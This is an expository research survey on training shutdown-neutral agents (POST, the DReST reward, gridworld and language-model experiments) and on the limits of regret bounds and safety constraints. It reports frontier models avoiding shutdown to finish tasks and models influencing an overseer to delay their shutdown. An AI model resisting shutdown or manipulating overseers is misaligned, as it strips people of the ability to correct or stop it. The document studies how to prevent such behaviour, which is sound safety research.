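- For each length taken separately, preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a utility function exists.
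- The "Ramsey Yardstick" puts the utility functions on a common scale. For example, a designer can train the agent to be indifferent between earning a dollar only if the run is short and earning one only if it is long, when both lengths are equally likely.
- The relation "at least as good as" is transitive.
- If two lotteries have the same odds over lengths, mixing each with the same third lottery does not change whether the agent is indifferent between them.

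Single runs of different lengths remain incomparable under Neutrality+. But the lotteries an agent faces in deployment all involve the same lengths, and Neutrality+ ranks any two of them unless their totals are equal. For those choices, it works like a completion that the designer has picked so that the chance of shutdown does not count. Thornley compares such an agent to one that maximizes expected utility while certain that it cannot affect when it is shut down.

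Leaving out the probabilities can lead to poor choices even when the agent has no influence over them. If the chance of early shutdown in the example were 99 per cent, the agent would still wait, although waiting would earn 3 cents on average and taking the money would earn a dollar. A designer could give short runs more weight through the yardstick, but that weight would not adjust to the odds in each situation. Neutrality+ also picks the wrong option in the paperclip case. If those two options are the only ones and both lengths have the same scale, allowing shutdown scores 4 and resisting scores 10.

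### The DReST reward

Thornley and colleagues designed a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) to train agents to satisfy POST. They tested it in gridworlds, small grids on which an agent moves one cell at a time and collects coins. A run ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent enters a cell with a button that delays shutdown.

The agent plays the same gridworld several times. Each run is a mini-episode, and the whole series is a meta-episode. In mini-episode i, a coin of value c earns the reward

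λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

The terms have the following meanings:

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1.
- a is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose the length it has chosen now.
- k is the number of available lengths, so (i − 1)/k is how often the agent would have chosen each length if it had divided its earlier choices equally.
- m is the largest total coin value the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length.

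The exponent measures how far the agent has overused a length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long run three times and the short run once. In the fifth mini-episode, the factor is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. Dividing by m gives the best short run and the best long run the same reward before this factor is applied.

The agent must not be able to observe or remember its earlier choices of length. With two mini-episodes and λ = 0.9, an agent that remembered its first choice could switch lengths in the second and earn 2.054. Without memory, every mini-episode looks the same to the agent, so it has to use the same probabilities in each and can vary the length only by choosing at random. The most it can then earn on average is 2.001.

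Two measures describe the result. Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ_l Pr(l) · log₂ Pr(l),

which with two lengths is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects on average, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose. An agent that always chooses the short run and collects everything there has a usefulness of 1.

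Thornley and colleagues prove that if a meta-episode has more than one mini-episode, every policy that maximizes expected return is maximally useful and maximally neutral. The factor in front of c/m is always positive, so collecting more of the available coins always increases the return. Among policies that collect them all, moving the probabilities of two lengths closer together also increases the return, because it makes repeats less common.

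### What a nearly optimal return certifies

The theorem covers only exactly optimal policies, which training seldom produces. The following calculation uses only the paper's reward formula but does not appear in the paper.

Take two lengths, two mini-episodes and λ = 0.9. Suppose that the agent collects every available coin and chooses the longer length with probability p each time. The first mini-episode earns 1. The second earns √0.9, about 0.949, if the agent repeats its choice, and 1/√0.9, about 1.054, if it does not. The expected return is therefore

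1 + 0.949 · (p² + (1 − p)²) + 1.054 · 2p(1 − p) ≈ 2.001 − 0.211 · (p − 0.5)².

A policy that always chooses the same length earns a return only 0.053 below the maximum of about 2.001. If the return is 0.01 (half a per cent) below the maximum, p can be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.72, so the policy may choose one length two and a half times as often as the other.

The return also combines the two goals in one number. A perfectly neutral agent that misses 3 per cent of the coins earns about 1.941. An agent that always chooses one length and misses none earns 1.949, so it looks better.

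Longer meta-episodes make the return much more informative about p. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 mini-episodes and the same λ for its gridworld agents. The same calculation then gives a maximum return of about 32.7, and at most 15.9 for an agent that always chooses one length. A return within 1 per cent of the maximum means that p is between about 0.42 and 0.58, whereas with two mini-episodes p could be anywhere between 0.19 and 0.81.

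A designer can't strengthen the incentive indefinitely. With λ = 0.5 and 64 mini-episodes, an agent that had always chosen one length would earn more than three billion times the normal reward for switching lengths in the last mini-episode. Both teams found that a small λ combined with long meta-episodes made training unstable and reduced usefulness.

Thornley and colleagues think the safety argument needs only a moderate amount of neutrality. An agent that freely tosses a biased coin and then gives something up to bias it further is still making a sacrifice for something it could have had for nothing. On their view, it may be enough to show that the agent chooses each length fairly often. With 32 mini-episodes, any return above 15.9 shows at least that the agent sometimes chooses each length.

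### Experiments

Thornley and colleagues first trained tabular agents, which store action probabilities for each situation separately instead of using a neural network. In their main gridworld, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with a default reward equal to the coin's value, each for 131,072 mini-episodes. The DReST agents scored 0.99 on neutrality and 0.90 on usefulness, while the default agents scored 0.20 on neutrality and 0.94 on usefulness.

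The default agents' score shows a weakness in the behavioural definition of preference. In a gridworld with two lengths, a neutrality of 0.20 corresponds to choosing one length about 97 per cent of the time. Under a literal reading of the definition, such an agent has no preference, because it does not always choose the same length. A usable test needs a threshold, which is missing from the theory.

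The tabular experiments covered eight other gridworlds, two of which together resemble a small-improvement test. In one, DReST agents chose at random between a coin worth 1 in a short run and the same coin in a long run. In the other, the coin in the long run was worth 2, and agents still chose at random. An agent that chose at random in both gridworlds would not be indifferent between the lengths. But Thornley and colleagues trained separate agents for each gridworld, so no agent faced both choices.

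Cullen and colleagues trained each agent on 976 gridworlds, and used another 96 for choosing settings and 200 for the final test. Many of the gridworlds were reflected, rotated or shifted copies of one another, but the test set came from 25 designs that the agents had never seen in any form. The agents were neural networks that trained for 100 million steps with PPO or A2C, two standard reinforcement learning methods.

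They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written versions of the problem. Each prompt offered five options, including a lower-value coin without pressing the button and a higher-value coin after pressing it. The coins were worth 1 to 25 in training and 30 to 55 in the 1,000 test prompts. The table gives test scores averaged over five training runs.

| Agent | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
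|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Default | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | Default | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Default | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DReST | 1.000 | 0.966 |

The DReST gridworld agents were more useful than the default agents on the test set, by 11 per cent with PPO and 17 per cent with A2C. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice kept the DReST agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely. With PPO, the default agents had been more useful in training, scoring 0.947 against the DReST agents' 0.886.

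The neutrality scores are averages, so agents with the same score can behave very differently, in ways that would matter a great deal to a designer worried about shutdown. An agent that scores 0.75 could have split its choices 79 to 21 in every gridworld, or it could have been perfectly neutral in three quarters of them and always chosen the same length in the rest.

The language model provides better evidence of incomparability. In one set of 1,000 test answers, it took the lower coin without pressing the button 564 times, pressed the button for the higher coin 436 times, and never pressed the button and then took the lower coin. The higher coin was worth between 1 and 25 more than the lower one, and the high average neutrality means the model's choices were close to random on most prompts. An indifferent agent would have switched to the long run once the coin there improved. However, the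 model's explanations don't fit incomparability. In the examples that Cullen and colleagues print, the explanations describe either pressing the button or not pressing it as optimal, depending on which answer the model has just given.

### The cost in performance

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), David Thorstad argues that this training reduces performance too much. He compares a neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because they will have more money if they don't pay, whether or not they end up in jail. This person ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent collects as much as it can for each possible run length but ignores that it could make the run longer.

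Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100. An agent that chooses between them with equal probability collects 50.5 coins on average, while one that always chooses the long run collects 100. Both have a usefulness of 1, because usefulness is measured only against the coins available for the chosen length. The difference in coins collected is the loss that can grow without limit, although with two equally likely lengths it is always less than half of what the long run offers. The DReST agents' higher test scores do not resolve the objection, because those scores are based on the same measure.

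Thornley had already considered the charge of faulty reasoning, using a case of James Joyce's in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. Whether or not you find the windscreen smashed, you would rather have kept the money, but paying makes damage less likely. Refusing is a mistake because you would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windscreen. A POST agent has no corresponding preference between a long run and a short one, so by its own standards it makes no mistake. The agent is therefore consistent, but its users may prefer the longer run, and they bear the loss.

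A better reply is that the coin toss is specific to gridworlds, where the agent knows exactly how long each run will last. In deployment, an agent that satisfied Neutrality+ would not toss a coin between working for one hour and working for ten. It would make long-term investments, as in the example with $1 now or $3 later. The remaining drawback is that it would give up nothing to prevent a shutdown, even an accidental one that its users would also want to prevent. Cullen and colleagues have not yet measured how much such agents achieve when the score does not depend on the chosen length.

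Thorstad also questions whether the problem is serious enough to justify the drawbacks. He reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs to finish a task. Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut this to 2 per cent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. Thorstad argues that an agent which cares what people want will treat a request to shut down as a reason to stop.

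Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality as a backup for agents that do not care what people want. They expect it to be easier to train than full alignment, because anyone can observe how long a run lasted and the rule is simple. They acknowledge that training it reliably might be just as hard.

### Missing bounds and new settings

The theorem describes the best policy but not how much training it takes to get near it. Neither team proves a finite-sample bound, which would limit the shortfall after a given number of meta-episodes. In a fixed gridworld with two lengths, the return falls steadily as p moves away from 0.5, so sublinear regret on the DReST return would mean that a memoryless agent's choices approach an even split in all but a vanishing share of meta-episodes. Such a bound would be more informative than one on Pareto regret because the designer has built random choice into the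 DReST reward, whereas an agent can keep Pareto regret low without ever randomizing.

The bound would apply only to the gridworlds used in training, and the experiments suggest that neutrality weakens outside them. With PPO, neutrality after 100 million steps fell from 0.845 in training to 0.747 on the test set. When Cullen and colleagues trained for 20 million steps on only the 34 original designs, without reflections, rotations or shifted copies, it fell from 0.846 in training to 0.524 on the test set. Training on all 976 gridworlds for 20 million steps gave a test neutrality of 0.805, so variety helped a great deal. That is higher than the 0.747 after 100 million steps, which suggests that longer training may have made neutrality carry over less well.

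Memory is another untested difference. Many deployed agents keep records of earlier runs, and the theorem does not cover an agent that can look up which lengths it chose before. This could matter in the experiments Cullen and colleagues plan with language-model agents that operate computers and browse the web.

The step from lengths that are certain to lotteries over lengths has had one small test, and the results were discouraging. Cullen and colleagues gave their language models 100 prompts in which the agent could influence when a human overseer shut it down. In the example they print, leaving the overseer alone gives a 90 per cent chance of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10 per cent chance of a late one with 46. Influencing the overseer gives a 25 per cent chance of an early shutdown with 8 coins and a 75 per cent chance of a late one with 30. Influencing the overseer raises the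 expected number of coins from 23.5 to 24.5 but lowers the number for each length, so an agent that satisfied Neutrality would never do it.

The default model chose to influence the overseer 91 per cent of the time and the DReST model 47 per cent. Cullen and colleagues present this as a test of whether DReST makes a model easier to shut down, but a model that picked one of the two answers at random would choose influence about 50 per cent of the time. The DReST model may have learned to choose at random without learning when it should not. Repeating the test while making influence a steadily worse option would help to show whether this is what happened, since a model that only chose at random would keep choosing influence about half the time.

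## What low regret leaves out about safety

An agent that is perfectly neutral about when it shuts down can still do several kinds of harm while it is running. This is true even if its regret is low and the designer has specified the right partial order, rather than learning a faulty one from people's answers. The order covers only what the designer measured, and the bound limits only total regret.

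### Unsafe options that nothing dominates

Let the two objectives in the running example be task success and safety. Arm A = (1, 0) then completes the task perfectly and is as unsafe as possible. It is still in the Pareto set, because no other arm does as well at the task, so an agent that always chooses A has no Pareto regret and no Pareto-violation regret. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025), in *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback*, point out that the usual methods for finding Pareto sets put no limits on the arms, so an arm can do very badly on one objective and stay in the set because it does well on another. In a clinical trial, such an arm might be an effective drug that is far too toxic.

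The designer could rule out the dangerous arm A by choosing an ordering cone that ranks C = (0.4, 0.4) above it, but this would also rank B = (0, 1) above C, a comparison that was meant to stay open. C beats A only if every admissible weight on safety is above 0.6, and at those weights B also beats C. A minimum safety score of 0.3 removes A without ranking B and C.

A missing objective can do more damage than a missing limit. Suppose a delivery robot can drive through a playground or keep to the road. On speed and energy use, the playground scores (0.9, 0.8) and the road (0.8, 0.7). If safety were a third objective, with a score of 0.2 for the playground and 1 for the road, the two routes would be incomparable. Without it, the playground dominates, and the robot incurs a Pareto regret of 0.1 each time it takes the road. To achieve sublinear regret, the robot must then drive through the playground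 almost every time, so learning better makes it more dangerous. The regret doesn't reveal the mistake because it is calculated only from the listed objectives.

### Rare disasters

If each bad round adds 1 to the regret, a regret of √T allows 1,000 bad rounds in a million. Over a hundred million rounds it allows 10,000, although their share falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent. A regret of log T allows only about 14 bad rounds in a million, but that is still too many if each one kills somebody.

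The best arm can also be the one that causes disasters. Suppose a safe arm always pays 0.99, while a risky arm pays 1 except in one round in 10,000, when a disaster occurs and it pays 0. The risky arm pays 0.9999 on average, so a learner with sublinear regret chooses it almost always and causes about 100 disasters in a million rounds. A learner that always chose the safe arm would have a regret of 9,900. The designer can make the safe arm best by scoring a disaster at −1,000, but standard regret bounds grow in proportion to the range of rewards. A bound of √T becomes about 1,000√T, which still allows about 1,000 disasters. The learner also has to discover the risk, and it would typically try the risky arm thousands of times before the first disaster.

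Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat each reward as the chance of getting through a round without a catastrophe, and multiply the rewards instead of adding them. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent in every round, the average loss is only 0.001, but the chance of getting through a million rounds is less than 1 in 10^434. To keep the total risk over those million rounds below 1 per cent, the risk per round must be below about one in a hundred million. They therefore require the total regret, not just the average, to go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

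Most bounds also average over runs, although a designer may deploy an agent only once. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, show that algorithms tuned for the lowest possible expected regret necessarily have a heavy tail of very bad runs. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) summarizes the result as a probability of at least order 1/T that regret grows linearly with T. At that rate, these runs add only a constant to the expected regret and hardly affect the bound. They can happen when the best arm does badly in its first few trials and the learner then rarely tries it again. Fan and Glynn make these runs less likely by making the algorithm explore more, which raises its expected regret.

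### Actions that cannot be undone

A trap is an action whose harm no later action can repair. Consider two environments in which the first choice decides everything. In one, action *a* leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and action *b* to a reward of 0. In the other, the two actions swap roles. The learner does not know which environment it is in, and has seen nothing before it first acts, so it chooses *a* with the same probability p in both. Its expected regret after T rounds is

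- (1 − p)(T − 1) in the environment where *b* is fatal;
- p(T − 1) in the environment where *a* is fatal.

These add up to T − 1, so one of them is at least (T − 1)/2. No learner can have sublinear regret in both environments, whatever it does afterwards. If the fatal action is worse on every objective, the argument also applies to Pareto regret.

We can add a third action, waiting, which pays 0.5 in every later round. A learner that waits has a regret of (T − 1)/2 in both environments, the same as one that tosses a coin between *a* and *b*, even though waiting never causes the fatal outcome and tossing a coin causes it half the time.

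*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes traps as a big open question that limits mathematical models of agents in the real world. Researchers have found several assumptions under which sublinear regret is possible again:

- **Resets.** If the learner returns to a starting state after every H steps, a mistake costs at most H. The bound of Wu and colleagues for revealed weights relies on this.
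- **No traps.** If the learner can get from any state to any other, a mistake costs at most what it loses on the way back.
- **Prior knowledge.** The learner may know in advance which actions are fatal, or know a policy that is safe.
- **An adviser.** The learner may ask someone who knows what to do.

Some work instead redefines regret, comparing the learner at each step only with the best it could still do. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that, under this definition, a learner that has already taken a fatal action counts as optimal, because all its remaining options are equally bad.

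Their own method uses an adviser, whom they call a mentor. In each round, the learner does the following:

1. Predict the mentor's action from the mentor's earlier answers.
2. Look for a similar stored state in which the mentor took that action. If there is one, take the action.
3. If there is none, ask the mentor, copy the answer and store it.
4. In a random share of the remaining rounds, ask anyway to improve the predictions.

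The learner never has to try a dangerous action to find out that it is dangerous. If n numbers describe a state, both its regret and the number of questions it asks grow roughly like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The learner is compared with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so falling into a trap the mentor would have avoided adds to its regret in every later round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner asks about 32,000 questions in a million rounds when n is 1, and about 530,000 when n is 10. With n at 10, it takes about 10^44 rounds for the share of rounds with a question to fall to 1 per cent. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is barely sublinear when n is large.

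The proof also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known and fairly simple class, that similar states call for similar actions, and that the learner measures similarity perfectly. The first assumption is hard to drop. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, a learner that asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

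Asking a mentor is like leaving a decision to a person, but the learner asks when a state is unfamiliar, not when its options are incomparable. If it knows the state well, it chooses between incomparable options A and B without asking. It copies the mentor's choice, so if the mentor always picked A, the learner will too.

### Uncertain probabilities

A regret bound covers only the environments that the learner considers possible. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two actions, one of which is always better. The learner takes the worse action for as long as its observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1. In a bandit problem the observations are independent, so the pattern soon breaks and the learner makes fewer than three wrong choices on average. Its regret is therefore small in every bandit problem, but it keeps taking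 the worse action forever in an environment where the observations always alternate.

No learner can hold an exact model of the whole world, even if it considers more environments. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) lets the learner model what it can predict and leave the rest open. Each arm has a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. In every round, an adversary called nature may pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set. In one example, a city sets its traffic lights without knowing how many residents will drive to the beach and how many to the cinema. The expected total of these trips stays the same, but the split varies unpredictably from day to day and may depend on the lights.

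Using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one can make expected rewards incomparable. Suppose the two numbers in each reward vector are now the rewards in dry and wet weather, and the chance of rain could be anything from 0 to 1. Then the expected reward of A could be anything from 0 to 1, and so could that of B, while C's is 0.4 and D's is 0.2. Under a unanimity rule, one arm is at least as good as another if its expected reward is at least as high under every distribution. This gives the Pareto order again. The rule has the same form as the representation of Dubra and colleagues, with a set of probability distributions in place of a set of utility functions.

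Kosoy uses a worst-case rule instead, which gives each arm the lowest expected reward in its credal set:

| Arm | Dry | Wet | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Every arm now has a single number, so the ranking is complete: C comes first, then D, then A and B in a tie. D ranks above A even though A's reward in dry weather is five times D's. The rule also treats A and B as equally good rather than incomparable, since raising both of A's rewards by 0.01 puts A ahead.

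Regret over N rounds is the shortfall from the best worst-case reward:

N · max_x min_{ζ ∈ P(x)} E_ζ[r] − min_ν E_ν[Σ_t r_t].

Here P(x) is the credal set of arm x, r is the reward, and ν is any strategy by which nature picks distributions from these sets. In the example, the benchmark is the 0.4 per round from arm C. Choosing between A and B by coin toss does not help, because nature may pick the weather after seeing which arm the learner chose.

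Kosoy's algorithm is optimistic about which credal sets are the true ones but pessimistic within each set. It finds the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward among those still consistent with the data, plays that hypothesis's best arm until the results rule out a substantial part of the remaining hypotheses, and repeats. Its expected regret is at most of order

(R / s) · D² · W^(5/6) · √N + D² · C,

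up to logarithmic factors. D is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, W is the number of linear conditions that a hypothesis places on an arm's average outcome, and C is the range of rewards. R and s describe the geometry of the problem. R measures the size of the hypotheses, and s is small when a credal set meets the boundary of the possible outcomes at a shallow angle.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend this to a general theory in which an "action" may be a whole policy for an episode. They also define regret as the largest shortfall, over everything nature could do, from T times the best worst-case reward. Their main bound is

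regret ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ.

dec(ε), a version of the decision-estimation coefficient, is roughly the loss per round that the learner cannot avoid while its data cannot distinguish models within a distance ε of each other. The square of ε is the learner's total estimation error divided by T. α limits how much the learner overestimates its rewards, and δ is the probability that these error limits fail. If dec(ε) is proportional to ε and the total error grows only logarithmically, regret grows like √T. For Kosoy's linear problems, this reduces the factor D² to D. For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, regret is of order H√(S³AT), but Appel and Kosoy have no efficient algorithm that achieves it. This bound does not solve the problem of traps, because the episodic setting includes resets.

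The worst-case rule gives some protection against misjudged odds, but it still ranks all the arms and measures regret against the top one. One could instead define regret by unanimity, as the largest amount by which some arm beats the chosen one under every distribution. This is the Pareto gap with distributions in place of objectives, so an agent could keep it at zero by assuming that the weather is always dry and always choosing A. The unanimity rule leaves some arms unranked against each other, but low regret under it would not show that the agent had also left them unranked.

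### Limits on harm

Even with worst-case rewards, a large enough gain can offset a harm. A constraint prevents this by removing unacceptable options before the agent compares the rest. How much protection this gives depends on whether the constraint limits average or actual harm, and on what the agent knows at the start.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, limit the expected cost of each episode, where cost measures harm. The learner starts with a fallback policy that it knows to be within the limit. When it wants to explore another policy, it computes a pessimistic estimate w of that policy's expected cost. If w is above the limit, the learner uses the fallback with probability

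λ = (w − limit) / (w − fallback's cost).

Suppose the limit is 1, the fallback costs 0.8 and w is 1.6. Then λ is 0.75 and the expected cost is at most 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 1. If the fallback cost 0.98, the learner would have to use it in 97 per cent of such episodes. A fallback whose cost is close to the limit therefore slows learning.

Their algorithm first looks for a safer fallback, staying within the limit as it does so, and then uses that one. Let d be the margin by which the original fallback meets the limit, and ρ the largest margin that any policy achieves. The regret over T episodes is of order

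√T/ρ + 1/(dρ),

and they prove that no safe algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. With d at 0.01, ρ at 0.5 and a million episodes, this comes to about 2,200, against about 100,000 for a learner that keeps the original fallback. These figures leave out constants and the size of the problem.

With high probability, every episode meets the limit, but only on average over the learner's own coin toss. In the example, a quarter of the episodes follow a policy whose cost may be 1.6. The running example has the same problem if safety is the second objective. Choosing between A and B with a fair coin gives an average safety of 0.5, which meets a minimum of 0.3 even though safety is 0 in half the rounds.

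*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi et al., 2026) prevents this kind of averaging by limiting the expected cost of every step. An action counts as safe only if its own cost is within the limit and every state it could lead to also has a safe action, which rules out dead ends. But the learner knows only that some safe policy exists, so it finds out which actions are unsafe partly by taking them. The total excess over the limit grows like √T in the worst case. With ten states, four actions and a million episodes of ten steps, the leading term is about 63,000, again without constants.

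Even a limit on every step allows disasters if it applies to expected cost and some actions have unpredictable effects. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, therefore limit the actual cost, which must stay below a threshold with probability at least 1 − δ in each round. Their main example is a drug dose that scales both the average side effects and their variability. The learner may use a fraction g of the full effect only if

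g · (average cost + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ threshold,

where κ bounds the spread of the noise. Suppose the average cost at full dose is 0.5, the threshold is also 0.5 and κ is 0.2. A limit on expected cost would allow the full dose, and side effects would exceed the threshold in about half the rounds if the noise were symmetric. With δ = 0.01, the learner may use only 45 per cent of the full effect. This still allows up to 10,000 violations in a million rounds on average. To bring that down to one, δ must be one in a million, which reduces the fraction to 32 per cent.

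The table compares the three results, with T as the number of rounds or episodes.

| Limit applies to | What the learner needs at the start | Violations while learning | Regret grows like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per episode | A policy known to be within the limit | None, with high probability | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) |
| Expected cost per step | Some safe policy exists | Total excess of order √T | √T |
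| Actual cost per round | A harmless action and a known dose–effect curve | Up to a share δ of rounds | √T |

In each case, regret is measured against the best policy or action that respects the limit, so it doesn't count the reward lost to the limit itself. Learners can also reduce violations without a known fallback, but their regret may grow faster. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) tightens the limits by a margin that shrinks over time. Total violation then barely grows, but regret grows like T^(5/6), which is 100,000 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √T. A fallback can also be used to set a minimum reward rather than to limit harm. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) notes that a learner required only to achieve a fixed fraction of a baseline's return may have linear regret. If the fraction is 90 per cent,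 regret could be as high as 0.1T.

All these limits can be combined with a partial order because they determine which options are acceptable, not how to rank them. Kone and colleagues do this directly by looking for the Pareto set of the arms that meet a list of linear limits. They show that finding the acceptable arms first and then comparing them can be arbitrarily wasteful, because the first stage might spend a long time on an arm that barely meets a limit even though another acceptable arm clearly dominates it. Their algorithm can reject an arm either for failing a limit or for being dominated, and it reports which reason applied. But like the other identification methods, it does not restrict exploration.

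The three learners in the table each pursue a single reward. By the argument that one objective is enough, running any of them on one objective also keeps Pareto regret low among the acceptable options. With a minimum safety score of 0.3, such a learner would settle on C if it pursued task success and on B if it pursued safety. It would avoid A in both cases, but it would not leave the choice between B and C open.

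Putting safety first in a lexicographic order goes further than setting a limit. As *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025) notes, this produces a total order, so it would rank B above C even if B were only slightly safer. A limit avoids this, but the designer has to choose a number, and options just above and just below it are treated very differently. With a minimum of 0.3, an option at (1, 0.29) is unacceptable while one at (0, 0.31) is acceptable.

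A known safe fallback may be the hardest requirement to meet. Giving no drug is a plausible fallback for a dosing system, but a car at speed cannot safely do nothing. For many agents, the natural fallback is to shut down. Zuo and Stradi's rule would then raise the chance of a short run whenever the alternative looked too harmful, even if the designer did not want the agent to give up anything to change that chance. The designer would have to decide whether the limit on harm or neutrality about run length takes priority.
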